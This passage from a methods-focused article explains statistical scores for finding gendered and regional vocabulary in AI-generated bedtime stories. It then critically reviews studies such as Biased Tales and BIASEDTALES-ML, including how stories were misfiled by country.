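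"Log-odds" can also refer to a different formula. *InsideOut* (2025), which compared interview scripts written for different cultures, took the logarithm of a word's count in one culture divided by its count in all the others, with a small constant added to each count. This formula leaves out the sizes of the two sets. For "flower" it would give the logarithm of 400/510, or −0.24, which wrongly makes the word look less typical of daughters. The error also affects the ranking by z-score. Common words have small standard errors, so their z-scores fall the most.

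*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* does account for size, adding 1 both to the number of documents with the word and to the total. This keeps the log-odds finite for words that never occur, but a word in every document still has infinite log-odds. Adding 2 to the total instead of 1 keeps the log-odds finite in both cases.

Monroe and colleagues recommend a Laplace prior for producing a short list of words instead of a complete ranking, because it sets most differences to exactly zero. They checked it on speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where the parties have little to disagree about, and almost no words kept a nonzero difference. The Laplace prior takes much more computation than the Dirichlet prior.

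### Normalised mutual information

Pointwise mutual information compares how often a word and a group occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated. In the invented table, 400 of 3,000 stories, or 13.3%, are for daughters and contain "flower". Since 30.3% of all stories contain the word and a third are for daughters, the expected share is 10.1%. The logarithm of 13.3/10.1 is 0.28. The normalised version divides this by its largest possible value:

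NPMI = ln[p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c))] / −ln p(w, c)

Here p(w, c) is the share of stories that belong to group c and contain word w, and p(w) and p(c) are the overall shares for the word and the group. The result for "flower" is 0.28/2.01, or 0.14. As with the correlation, 0 means no association and 1 means the word and the group only occur together.

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026) used this score, calculated from uses of each word, to rank the vocabulary for 193 nationalities before masking the top words. The score suits a study with many small groups because it depends less on group size than the correlation does. With rates of 40% and 25.5%, the score falls from 0.14 when the group makes up one in three of the data to 0.10 when it makes up one in 28, while the correlation falls from 0.15 to 0.06.

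The normalised score still favours rare words, though less than the plain version does. "Teapot", for example, still scores slightly higher than "flower". *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (2016), which compared the words typical of male and female streamers' channels, instead used log-odds with an informative prior, because that method can detect differences in frequent words without exaggerating chance variation in rare ones. The problem is less serious in Bhatt and colleagues' study, because they used the ranking to decide which words to remove, and removing a few words that ranked highly by chance does little harm. Such words would be misleading in a published list of "words for Kenyan children".

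Another popular score, tf-idf, multiplies how often a group uses a word by a logarithm that shrinks as more groups use it. Search engines use tf-idf to find the words that set one document apart from thousands of others. Monroe and colleagues point out that it stops working with only two groups, because any word that both use at least once scores zero. That would include "flower".

### Comparing whole vocabularies

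All of these scores apply to one word at a time. To measure how far two vocabularies differ overall, Ouyang and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence on the adjectives that describe the hero. If P and Q are the two distributions, meaning the share of each adjective in stories for boys and for girls, and M is their average, then:

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) ln[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) ln[Q(w)/M(w)]

The sums run over every word in the vocabulary. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical. If they have no word in common, it is 0.69 with natural logarithms or 1 with base-2 logarithms. For a vocabulary with two entries, "contains flower" (40% in one distribution and 25.5% in the other) and "contains no flower" (60% and 74.5%), the divergence is 0.012.

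The divergence has no direction, so it doesn't show which words differ or which group uses them more. It is also never negative, so chance always pushes it up. Two samples of 10,000 adjectives, both drawn at random from the same 1,000 equally common ones, would have a divergence of about 0.025 rather than zero. Halving the size of both samples would roughly double that figure.

This may explain part of a result in *BIASEDTALES-ML*. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, had higher divergence between boys and girls in Swahili and Russian, which Ouyang and colleagues connect with the poor quality of its stories. They also measured direction, using the logarithm of the ratio of a category's frequency in stories for boys to its frequency in stories for girls, and the model scored close to zero in every category. Chance would produce high divergence with no consistent direction in a small sample. The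 model had lost over 40% of its Swahili stories, but 96.5% of its Russian stories had passed the language check, so a shortage of stories is a weaker explanation for the Russian result.

The remedy is to measure how much divergence chance produces. The researcher shuffles the labels "boy" and "girl" at random among the prompts, recalculates the divergence, and repeats this a few hundred times. Only the amount by which the divergence with the real labels exceeds the divergence with shuffled labels is evidence of a difference.

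Ouyang and colleagues handled rare events more simply, by limiting their directional score to between −2 and 2, which corresponds to a ratio of about 7.4 in either direction. This keeps extreme values from dominating a chart, but a chance result from a handful of stories and a strong association found in thousands can both score exactly 2.

### False alarms across a whole vocabulary

A z-score beyond 1.96 is fairly good evidence when a researcher tests a single word chosen in advance. But a set of bedtime stories might contain 10,000 different words, and testing each one at the 5% level would give about 500 false alarms even if the model treated every group identically. Testing the same words for 28 nationalities would give about 14,000 false alarms. Many would look meaningful, because it is easy to think of a reason why "lantern" or "river" should go with one country.

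*Marked Pedagogies* kept words that had a z-score beyond 1.96 and occurred at least 30 times. The minimum count removes the words with the least reliable scores, but it doesn't eliminate false positives. If 2,000 words meet the minimum, about 100 will still have z-scores beyond 1.96 by chance.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 10,000 words, this raises the cut-off from 1.96 to about 4.6, still well below the 8.1 for "flower". The correction makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses many real, moderate differences. Researchers who can tolerate a few errors often use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the words they report. With a limit of 5%, a list of 60 words would contain about three false alarms on average.

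### Repeats of the same prompt

The standard error of 0.08 assumes that the 3,000 stories are independent, which they aren't if several come from the same prompt. If a model's first story for an Indian mother and her daughter features a garden, its next story from that prompt is more likely to feature one too. *Biased Tales* has about 15 stories for each prompt and only nine prompts for each nationality.

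How much this matters depends on the number of stories per prompt, m, and on how strongly two stories from the same prompt resemble each other. If ρ is the correlation between them in whether they contain the word, the variance grows by this factor:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the invented stories came from 300 prompts with ten stories each, and ρ was 0.2 for "flower". The factor would be 2.8 and the standard error would rise from 0.08 to 0.14. The z-score would fall from 8.1 to 4.8, and the interval for the odds ratio would widen from 1.66–2.29 to 1.49–2.55. "Flower" would still pass the stricter cut-off, but a z-score of 3 for another word would drop to 1.8. If all ten stories from each prompt were identical, the 3,000 stories would contain no more information than 300.

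In practice nobody has to estimate ρ for every word, because resampling by prompt takes it into account automatically. The procedure, which statisticians call a cluster bootstrap, works like this for the invented stories:

1. Draw 100 of the 100 daughter prompts at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same with the 200 other prompts.
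2. Take all ten stories from every prompt drawn and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, and use the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

If each nationality appears with a daughter, a son and a child, as in *Biased Tales*, it is better to draw each nationality with all its prompts. A country whose stories often mention flowers will then affect all three genders equally, as it does in the real data.

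Shuffling the gender labels can account for both repeated prompts and false alarms. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels among the prompts of each nationality, giving all the stories from a prompt the same label, then calculates a z-score for every word in the vocabulary and records the largest. After 1,000 shuffles, a suitable cut-off is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. A word that passes it in the real data has a higher score than the top-scoring word usually gets by chance.

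Neither method can correct for a topic that is common in the whole collection. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) searched its whole collection of 145,090 texts for the two-word phrases most typical of each model, so that the topic of a single run would not dominate. The top phrase for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was still "merkle root", a term from cryptography, and according to the paper, such phrases partly reflect the topic as well as the model's style.

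### Which score for which purpose

A study should always report the percentage of stories in each group that contain the word, and the number of stories and prompts. Readers can understand 40% and 25.5% without knowing any statistics, and they can use these figures to calculate the correlation, the odds ratio and the normalised mutual information.

The z-score of the log-odds with an informative prior, with a cut-off from shuffled prompts, is the best choice for ranking words within a single comparison, such as daughters against sons. It isn't suitable for comparing studies because it rises with the number of stories. With ten times as many stories and the same percentages, the z-score for "flower" would rise from 8.1 to about 26. To test whether a word is more closely tied to gender or to nationality, researchers should compare log-odds ratios, which don't depend on group size, and report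 their intervals, which are wider for a small group such as a single nationality.

Normalised mutual information is useful for picking out marker words for dozens of groups at once, provided each word appears in stories from a reasonable number of different prompts. Jensen-Shannon divergence suits questions about the vocabulary as a whole, and needs a shuffled baseline.

The correlation is adequate for comparing words within one group or between groups of equal size. It is also the only score in *Biased Tales*, so comparing a newer model with the published 0.15 for "flower" requires calculating the correlation with the same three equal-sized groups of daughters, sons and children.

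## What the word counts show for girls and boys

Lucy and Bamman measured differences between GPT-3's stories about girls and boys in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same texts and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. They removed the characters' names first and set the number of topics to 50. For each topic, they subtracted its average share of the stories with a masculine main character from its average share of the stories with a feminine one. The table gives the largest differences in percentage points, for all the stories and for the pairs that begin with the same sentence.

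| Topic | Some of its words | All stories | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | really, want, feel | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| Family | baby, sister, mom | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Appearance | woman, hair, face | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Politics | country, president | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| War | soldier, enemy | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Machines | ship, pilot, computer | −0.8 | −0.4 |

With 50 topics, the average topic takes up 2% of a story, so even 0.7 points is a sizeable difference. In the pairs, the family difference is half as large but the appearance difference hardly shrinks, which suggests that much of the family difference came from the opening sentences and the characters' names.

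Part of the gender difference in the appearance topic only restates the character's gender, because "woman" and "girl" are among the topic's top words. The direction of influence is also uncertain, because GPT-3 generated the character's gender as part of the story. A story that had already turned to war may have made "he" more likely. When a parent asks for a story for a daughter, the gender is set before the plot, so the plot can't influence it.

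Lucy and Bamman's other measure avoids the problem with "woman" and "girl", because it uses only the adjectives and verbs attached to the main character. They converted each word to a vector and measured how close it was to lists of words for appearance (201 words) and intellect (98 words). For power they needed a direction, since opposites such as "strong" and "weak" tend to have similar vectors. They averaged the vectors of 113 words for strength and dominance (A) and of 141 words for weakness, dependence, submission and fear (B), and scored each word x by the angle between its vector and the difference:

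S(x) = cos(x, A − B)

A positive score means the word is closer to strength. In the paired stories, feminine characters scored higher on appearance and lower on power. The intellect scores don't fit the usual stereotype. Feminine characters scored higher in the full set, and there was no reliable difference in the paired stories.

*Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (2024), a report by IRCAI, a research centre under the auspices of UNESCO, found similar vocabulary in stories by Meta's Llama 2, one of the models it tested. According to the trade publication TechCentral.ie, typical words in stories about boys and men included "treasure", "woods", "sea" and "adventurous". Those in stories about women included "garden", "love", "gentle", "hair" and "husband", and women had domestic jobs four times as often as men. The word "husband" appears because the list covers adults as well as children.

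### Flowers, dragons and princesses

Four of those words for women ("garden", "love", "gentle" and "hair") are also among the top words for daughters in *Biased Tales*. Rooein and colleagues pooled the stories from all three models to calculate the following correlations.

| Stories for | Words in the full text | Words describing the protagonist |
|---|---|---|
| Daughters | flower 0.15, garden 0.14, love 0.13, sky 0.12, night 0.11, light 0.11 | hair 0.11, black 0.08, gentle 0.08, imaginative 0.07, bright 0.05, loving 0.05 |
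| Sons | set 0.11, wisdom 0.09, dragon 0.08, returned 0.07, way 0.07, deep 0.07 | young 0.14, adventurous 0.06, hero 0.06, brave 0.05, eager 0.05, wise 0.05 |

Rooein and colleagues single out "wisdom" and "dragon" for boys, but the word most strongly associated with them is "set". Together with "returned" and "way", it suggests a hero who sets out on a journey and comes home. That is a guess, since "set" could also come from descriptions of the sun setting in bedtime stories.

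These correlations are all small. The correlation for "flower" is 0.15, which squared is about 0.02, so the child's gender accounts for about 2% of the variation in whether a story contains the word. If a tenth of all stories contain "dragon", its correlation of 0.08 means that the word appears in about 5 more of every 100 stories for sons than of every 100 other stories. If a third contain it, the difference is about 8. "Dragon" probably appears in only a minority of the stories for sons, and it appears in many of those for daughters too.

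The evidence is also stronger for the girls' words than for the boys'. With 5,531 independent stories, the standard error of a correlation near zero would be 0.013. But the collection has about 15 stories per prompt, and if two stories from the same prompt resemble each other as much as in the earlier invented example (ρ = 0.2), the standard error doubles to 0.026. "Flower", "garden" and "love" would still pass the strict cut-off of 4.6 standard errors for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, but "dragon" would be only about three standard errors from zero.

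The top words that Rooein and colleagues list for each model don't match their combined list. "Flower", "garden" and "love" are on none of the models' lists, although the sixth word for daughters has a correlation of only 0.09 in Llama 3's stories and 0.10 in Mixtral's. Every model wrote nearly the same number of stories for each gender, so a word's combined correlation can't be higher than the highest of its three separate ones, and "flower" should be on at least one list. "Lily" is missing from the combined list, even though its correlations with daughters are 0.25, 0.14 and 0.21 in the three models. The researchers must have filtered the words differently, so a word missing from one of these lists may still be associated with gender.

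The separate lists contain the study's strongest gendered word apart from names, GPT-4o's "princess", at 0.27. The setting labels fit this word, since GPT-4o labelled the family as wealthy in 7.8% of the stories for daughters, compared with 3.4% for sons and 3.1% for children of unstated gender. The neutral prompts show that the stories for daughters are the unusual ones. Magical places were also more common for daughters (20.4%, against 15.0% for sons), and mountains were more common for sons (23.9%, against 19.4%). Green places such as forests and hills made up 46% of the settings for both, so a greater share of countryside settings doesn't explain the flowers and gardens in the daughters' stories.

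In the best-known result from *Biased Tales*, attributes related to appearance increase by 55.26% when the protagonist is a girl. This increase is relative, so it could mean a rise from 2% to 3.1% or from 40% to 62%. Physical attributes made up 12.7% of all protagonist attributes. If the neutral stories fall halfway between those about boys and those about girls, the share would be about 10% for boys and 15.5% for girls. Most of a heroine's attributes would then still concern her mind, feelings or morals. The choice of model matters more than the protagonist's gender, since the share of physical attributes was 6.5% in Mixtral's stories and 19.1% in Llama 3's.

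The words describing the protagonist show the same pattern as the words from the full text, but more weakly. "Adventurous" and "brave" have correlations of only 0.06 and 0.05 with sons, and the strongest correlation, for "young", may come almost entirely from the phrase "young boy". When the three models are analysed separately, one shows a clearer contrast. In that model, "adventurous" correlates with sons at 0.19 and "brave" at 0.14, while "smile", "hair" and "eyes" each correlate with daughters at 0.18 or 0.19.

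### The same comparison in eight languages

*BIASEDTALES-ML* tests whether these associations extend beyond English. Instead of counting words in the full text, Ouyang and colleagues had another model, Qwen-3-14B, extract the protagonist's adjectives, setting keywords and any cultural references from each story. Two annotators checked the output for 800 stories, 100 in each language, and found that the story at least partly supported 85.6% of the extracted items. The annotators used translation software for languages they didn't speak.

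In the stories by Qwen-3-8B, "forest" and "river" were more typical of boys, while "kitchen" and "garden" were more typical of girls. "Garden" was also typical of wealthy families. By design, girls and boys had equal numbers of wealthy and working-class parents, so class can't explain why "garden" was more typical of girls.

Both of the larger models, Qwen-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, used communal words, which describe warmth and care for others, more often for girls than for boys in every language. The traits they associated with boys were less consistent. Qwen's typical adjectives for boys were about intellect ("wise", "clever", "thoughtful"), especially in Arabic and Russian. Llama's were about action ("resourceful", "adventurous"), especially in Japanese and Spanish, while its words for girls included "loving" and "gentle".

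Ouyang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B's scores across all categories and found that its English pattern had little or even negative similarity to its patterns in several other languages. Qwen's patterns were much more alike across languages. *StereoTales*, a 2026 study by the AI-testing company Giskard, found that harmful associations were usually specific to one language or shared within a cultural region. It covered 23 models, ten languages and more than 650,000 stories, and found over 1,500 statistically significant stereotypes, though these concern many demographic traits besides gender.

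Grammar might also contribute. Llama-3.1-8B's adjectives for boys and girls differed more in Spanish, Russian and Arabic, which have grammatical gender, than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Spanish uses "curioso" for a curious boy and "curiosa" for a curious girl, and counting these as two adjectives creates a difference where there is none. But the same procedure found no such gap between the two groups of languages in Qwen's stories, so word endings are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

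The near-zero scores of the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, may reflect a limited vocabulary rather than fairness. If a model calls every hero "kind" and "brave" and uses hardly any other adjectives, each category has the same share in stories for boys and girls, and the score is zero. A model that gave boys and girls the same wide range of personalities would also score zero. Ouyang and colleagues favour the first explanation, because the small model had a much narrower vocabulary and often used stock phrases such as "family values". It also showed other biases, linking working-class families with labour and Chinese families with industriousness. Researchers can detect a limited vocabulary by reporting the number of different adjectives next to the bias score.

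### Agency and warmth in sixteen models

Muthukumarana and colleagues published the most recent large comparison in November 2026, using dictionaries that psychologists compiled for traits such as agency and sociability. Researchers can't use a dictionary to find unexpected words like "flower", but they can use it to measure hundreds of words together that would be too rare to measure one by one. The changes in the last column are adjusted for differences between models, countries and storytellers.

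| Category | Daughters, per 1,000 words | Sons, per 1,000 words | Change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |
| Family | 5.0 | 4.8 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.02 | 0.04 | +112.4% |

The relative changes look large, but they amount to very few words because the stories are short. In 150 words, a son's story has on average less than half an agency word more than a daughter's, and less than one sociability word fewer. No parent would notice this in a single story, but a child who hears a new one every night might eventually hear hundreds.

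Career words more than doubled for sons, but the percentage increase is misleading because these words are rare. The collection of over 62,000 stories contains only 320 of them. The increase is about one extra career word in every 270 stories for sons.

Agency words were more frequent for sons, and communion words less frequent, in the combined results for each of the 35 countries and each of the 12 storytellers. The ratio of agency words to communion words was 16% higher for sons on average. It was higher in all 15 models with enough usable stories, although the difference for Mistral 7B was small enough to be chance. The sixteenth model, Llama 3.2 1B, had too few usable stories; this small model had also seemed unbiased in *BIASEDTALES-ML*.

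Models can have similar ratios for different reasons. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, gave sons about 10% more agency words than daughters and the same amount of communion words. In GPT-4.1's stories, only the communion words clearly differed. A developer correcting these models would have to change different parts of their vocabulary, and couldn't tell which parts from the ratio alone.

Newer models also don't necessarily have smaller differences. Most of the 16 models date from 2024 or 2025, and one of the most recent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the largest difference. Its ratio of agency to communion words was about 49% higher for sons than for daughters.

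Muthukumarana and colleagues also tested whether the dictionary-based word counts matched readers' judgments. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories, one for a daughter and one for a son, and judged which had more agency, warmth, problem-solving and so on. They agreed fairly well. Their judgments correlated with the word counts at 0.67 for communion, but at only 0.25 for agency and 0.04 for ability, and neither of the last two was distinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. A word count can include "decided" no matter which character made the decision. The higher communion in stories for daughters is therefore better supported than the extra agency in stories for sons, which has so far been shown only in the vocabulary.

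### More women in the stories

A developer who wants to counter stereotypes can start with the number of female characters. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a character with a given occupation. They ran 75 separate conversations for each of 106 occupations, for a total of 7,950 stories per model. The prompt requested the character's full name but didn't mention gender, and software inferred the gender from the first name. The inference was correct in 98.8% of the 3,000 stories that the researchers checked by hand.

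The characters were mostly women. At least 80% of the characters were female in 35 occupations, and at least 80% were male in only five. Women were also the majority in some occupations that people consider neutral or slightly masculine, such as lawyer. In contrast, 82% of the characters were male in stories by GPT-2 XL, a model from before developers routinely trained chatbots on human feedback.

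The order of the occupations, however, remained stereotyped. Suppose a model raises the share of women among carpenters from 5% to 40% and among nurses from 85% to 99%. Both shares have risen, but nursing is still the more female occupation. Chen, Zhan and colleagues compared such rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of occupations in the same order and −1 if they reverse every pair. GPT-4o's ranking had a tau of 0.57 with a ranking based on how masculine people rated each occupation in a 2003 study, and 0.54 with one based on the US workforce. Ignoring ties, 78% of pairs were in the same order as in the ratings and 77% in the same order as in the workforce. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 73% and 67%.

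All ten models were closer to the ratings than to the workforce figures, and the researchers conclude that the models follow human stereotypes more than reality. But the gap is very small for GPT-4o, and part of it may be an artefact because the labour statistics are coarser than the ratings. For example, "writer" and "author" have separate ratings but share one workforce figure. It is safer to conclude that the models' order resembles both the ratings and the workforce figures, and that adding women did little to change it.

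Chen, Zhan and colleagues suspect that the surplus of women comes from the later rounds of training that chat models go through. Their evidence is the contrast with GPT-2 XL, but that model is also much smaller, older and was trained on different text. Comparing one model before and after those rounds would be a better test. A model that keeps reusing a few female names could also produce a surplus without any attempt at correction.

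The surplus doesn't extend to every kind of story either. When Masoudian and colleagues asked GPT-4o for simple children's stories without naming a trait, about 72% of the gendered words were male. Masculine characters appeared in 65.2% of the animal stories that Finkley and colleagues collected from the newer GPT-5.1, so a model that favours women as lawyers can apparently still favour male animals.

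Models can describe women in stereotyped ways even when most of the people they write about are women. *More of the Same* (2025) examined biographies and personas that models wrote for people in various occupations. Women were well represented, but the wording still differed significantly by gender, and many of the differences matched stereotypes. Adding more women without changing how they are described also adds more stereotyped descriptions.

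### Asking the model to correct itself

Users can't retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, tested a method that uses the model's own account of its bias. They worked with 25 groups of occupations and requested 24 very short stories at a time, each about a different professional. The method has three steps:

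1. The model writes 24 stories, and the researchers count the characters by gender and ethnicity.
2. They show the model the result and ask it to explain the distribution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, attributed its many White and Asian managers to Western media and business stories.
3. They request 24 new stories with an equal balance and tell the model to take its explanation into account.

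The comparison prompt was a request for "an equal and balanced proportion of ethnicities and genders", without any explanation. The table shows the number of occupational groups, out of 25, in which each model wrote about exactly 12 women and 12 men.

| Model | No request for balance | Plain request | Request with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 21 | 17 |
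| GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 11 | 8 |

The explanation helped Claude, while Llama did better with the plain request. GPT-4 Turbo did worse with the explanation than with no request, and women outnumbered men in 17 of its 25 groups. With so few batches, chance could account for the difference between the plain request and the explanation in each of the three models. There was also little gender imbalance to correct, since women made up 51.5% of the characters before any intervention.

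Dimgba and colleagues report clearer gains for ethnicity and for combinations of ethnicity and gender. For the combinations, however, the prompt with the explanation also asked for gender balance "within each ethnicity", which the plain request did not. The improvement there may come from this more precise instruction.

The method suits a batch of stories, where a model can balance a woman in one with a man in the next. When a parent asks for one story about a daughter, the gender is already set, and the remaining issue is how the story portrays her. Dimgba and colleagues found that with the explanation in the prompt, Claude's frequent words for Asian and Pacific Islander characters shifted from "patient" and "explained" to "led" and "optimized". But they compared ethnic groups, and their stories were only one to three sentences long.

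Lucy and Bamman came closer to the parent's situation by examining stories whose opening sentence went against the stereotype. When the opening was about politics, GPT-3 stayed on the subject more if the character turned out to be masculine, and when it was about family, more if the character was feminine. Openings with intellectual verbs such as "interpret" or "critique" led to more intellectual descriptions of the character. Openings with verbs that convey power had no comparable effect. Even after such an opening, characters who weren't masculine had less power on average than masculine characters in general. However, GPT-3 had only the text it was continuing to go on, whereas a parent can tell a current chatbot outright that the princess kills the dragon.

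## What the word counts show for regions

Many of the regional words in *Biased Tales* name a place or an object, so they give a more concrete picture than the gendered words. Rooein and colleagues calculated the following correlations for six regional groups, using the full text of stories pooled from three models that date from 2024 or earlier.

| Region of the parent's nationality | Words with the highest correlation |
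|---|---|
| Africa | vast 0.29, desert 0.21, land 0.20, horizon 0.19, animal 0.18, wisdom 0.18 |
| Asia | forest 0.23, dragon 0.22, village 0.19, mountain 0.19, villager 0.17, flower 0.16 |
| Europe | Luna 0.17, forest 0.13, sparkling 0.10, clearing 0.09, tree 0.09, leaf 0.08 |
| Middle East | city 0.40, carpet 0.35, ancient 0.28, desert 0.28, people 0.21, land 0.20 |
| North America | Luna 0.22, shimmering 0.11, sparkling 0.11, forest 0.10, excitement 0.09, glow 0.07 |
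| South America | Luna 0.30, flower 0.12, forest 0.11, clearing 0.10, creature 0.06, branch 0.06 |

The Middle Eastern list has the highest correlations. Rooein and colleagues pick out "desert", "ancient" and "carpet", but the word with the strongest correlation is "city". The setting labels show a similar pattern, with 45.9% of the Iraqi stories, 31.9% of the Egyptian ones and 25.9% of the Iranian ones set in a city, compared with 0.7% of the German stories and none of the Japanese or Kenyan ones. Rooein and colleagues also found princes and other royal figures in the Iranian and Egyptian stories, which, together with the old cities and carpets, suggest the *Arabian Nights* at least as much as a desert.

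The discussion of "forest" also doesn't match the list. Rooein and colleagues connect the word with European and American settings, but its highest correlation is with Asian families, even after allowing for group size.

The name Luna comes first in three of the six lists, so it can't be a marker of any one region. Each correlation compares a region with all the other stories, so a name that is common in Europe and both Americas but rare elsewhere will correlate with all three regions. For the same reason, the lists leave out words that are common everywhere. "Village" is on the Asian list but not the European one, although 78% of the German stories are labeled as set in a village, compared with 82% of the Japanese ones.

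The lists for individual models are mostly names and animals, and as with "flower" and girls, the best-known words are missing from them. GPT-4o's top words for Africa are "Simba" (0.34), "Kofi" (0.24) and "elephant" (0.24). "Simba" is Swahili for "lion" and the name of the hero of Disney's *The Lion King*. The lists for the South American group include "colorful" for GPT-4o (0.24) and "vibrant" for Mixtral (0.26). Llama 3's strongest word for Europe is "rolling" (0.27), which probably describes hills.

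### Where the African desert comes from

Judging by the correlation of 0.21 between "desert" and Africa, African families seem to get stories about deserts, but the word lists have no figures for single countries. The setting labels do, and the next table gives them as percentages of each country's 135 stories. The remaining stories have no landscape label.

| Nationality | Desert | Greenery | Mountain | Water | Magical place |
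|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 60.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.2 |
| Sudanese | 52.6 | 20.7 | 3.0 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Malian | 32.6 | 50.4 | 1.5 | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Ethiopian | 1.5 | 45.9 | 43.7 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| South African | 1.5 | 59.3 | 25.9 | 2.2 | 8.1 |
| Kenyan | 0.7 | 75.6 | 22.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Nigerian | 0.0 | 87.4 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Iraqi | 41.5 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 25.2 | 14.8 |
| Iranian | 15.6 | 21.5 | 25.9 | 1.5 | 28.1 |
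| Afghan | 2.2 | 11.9 | 75.6 | 0.0 | 5.9 |

Egypt, Sudan and Mali, which all contain part of the Sahara, account for 197 of the 202 African stories set in a desert. The other four African countries together have five desert stories out of 540. None of the 135 Nigerian stories is set in a desert, and most take place somewhere green, so a general statement that these models set African stories in the desert would misinform readers about Nigeria.

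Rooein and colleagues don't say which countries belong to which region, so Egypt may not count as African here. The list of nationalities in their appendix has "Egyptian" between "Iraqi" and "Iranian", just before the other African nationalities, which suggests that they put Egypt in the Middle East. In that case, 120 of the 810 African stories (15%) are set in the desert, and Sudan and Mali account for 115 of them. Greenery is the setting of 57% of the stories in this group, which makes it nearly four times as common as desert, but it doesn't distinguish Africa from Germany or Thailand.

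The choice of countries matters just as much. In *BIASEDTALES-ML*, Ouyang and colleagues list Egypt under the Middle East, and their African group consists of Nigeria, Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa. Those four countries have five desert stories between them, so Rooein and colleagues would have found almost no deserts in the African stories if they had grouped the same stories this way.

With only nine prompts per country, the margin of error for Sudan is about ±16 percentage points, again assuming that stories from the same prompt are correlated (ρ = 0.2). Chance could therefore explain the order of Egypt and Sudan, but not the contrast between Sudan and Kenya.

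Larger groups make the problem worse. Rooein and colleagues also divided the countries into developed and developing ones, and "desert" has a correlation of 0.20 with the developing group. Yet Egypt, Sudan, Iraq, Mali and Iran account for 274 of the 292 desert stories in the 25 countries with usable figures. Mountain stories are also unevenly spread across Asia. The labels place 134 of the 135 Tajik stories in the mountains, but only four of the 135 Indonesian ones. Tajikistan is one of the most mountainous countries in the world, as Rooein and colleagues point out, but treating "mountain" as an Asian word hides the fact that the two countries are at opposite extremes.

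### Stories filed under the wrong country

The figures for the other three countries in the collection, the United States, Britain and Italy, have a different fault. Their percentages correspond to whole numbers of stories only if each country has 720 stories instead of 135. The extra 585 stories per country add up to 1,755, exactly the number of stories whose prompts named no nationality. These stories were apparently divided equally among the three countries during processing. They include the stories for Muslim, atheist and "Middle-Eastern" parents, which would explain why 6.5% of the "American" stories have a desert setting.

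The regional word lists probably have the same fault. According to the paper, the largest region makes up 30.9% of the stories, which matches a European group of Britain, Italy, Germany and Russia that includes the surplus. If that is the group, more than two thirds of the "European" stories come from prompts that mention no European nationality. For North America the share would be about four fifths, because that group appears to contain only the United States. Rooein and colleagues measured how similar the stories within each group are, and "North American" and "American" have the same score for all three models. Mexico must then be in the South American group with Brazil.

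This limits what the lists for Europe and North America can show. "Luna" has a correlation of 0.31 with atheist parents and 0.28 with Latino parents, and stories from both sets of prompts may have counted as American or European. Words such as "sparkling" and "shimmering" may be typical of these models' bedtime stories when no country is mentioned, rather than of stories for European or American families in particular. The lists for Africa, Asia and the Middle East are more reliable because the surplus stories affect them only as part of the comparison group.

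The misfiled stories also undermine a result about variety. Rooein and colleagues report that the stories for Italian families are the most varied and those for Sri Lankan families the least. On their scale, where higher means more similar, the Italian stories average 47%, the American ones 49% and the British ones 52%. India is next at 53%, and Sri Lanka is last at 61%. The three countries with the most varied stories are also the three with the surplus, and a set that mixes stories for many different religions and ethnicities will be more varied.

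### Labels that are wider than a country

When a parent's prompt described the family as "Middle-Eastern" instead of naming a country, 76.3% of the stories had a desert setting, a higher share than for any single country. With nine prompts behind each figure, the difference from Egypt (60.7%) could be due to chance, but the differences from Iraq (41.5%) and Iran (15.6%) are too large for that.

The words show the same effect. "Desert" has a correlation of 0.87 with "Middle-Eastern" among the six ethnic labels, which is possible only if the word appears in more than three quarters of the stories for that label. All three models contributed, but their strongest words for a desert landscape differed: "oasis" in GPT-4o's stories (0.58), "dune" in Llama 3's (0.70) and "sand" in Mixtral's (0.73).

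One plausible explanation is that a country's name has its own associations, which make a desert setting less likely. Nearly 30% of the Egyptian stories have a water setting, presumably the Nile in most cases, and the Iranian stories are spread across mountains, greenery and magical places. "Middle-Eastern" has only the region's general associations in the training text, which may be few. No one has tested this explanation on these models, but it fits the other ethnic labels too.

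"Asian" is the clearest parallel. Its strongest words are the names Ling (0.53) and Mei (0.45), followed by "dragon" (0.43). GPT-4o's top six words for this label are all short names, such as Mei, Lin and Ming, and most are familiar as Chinese names. When the prompts named Asian countries, the lists also contained Linh, Rohan and Meera, which are common in Vietnam and India. A request from an "Asian" parent therefore tends to produce a Chinese-sounding family, which is of little use to parents from Sri Lanka or the Philippines. The paper doesn't break "dragon" down by country, so we can't tell whether the word also appears in stories for Indian and Indonesian families or mostly in those for Chinese and Vietnamese ones.

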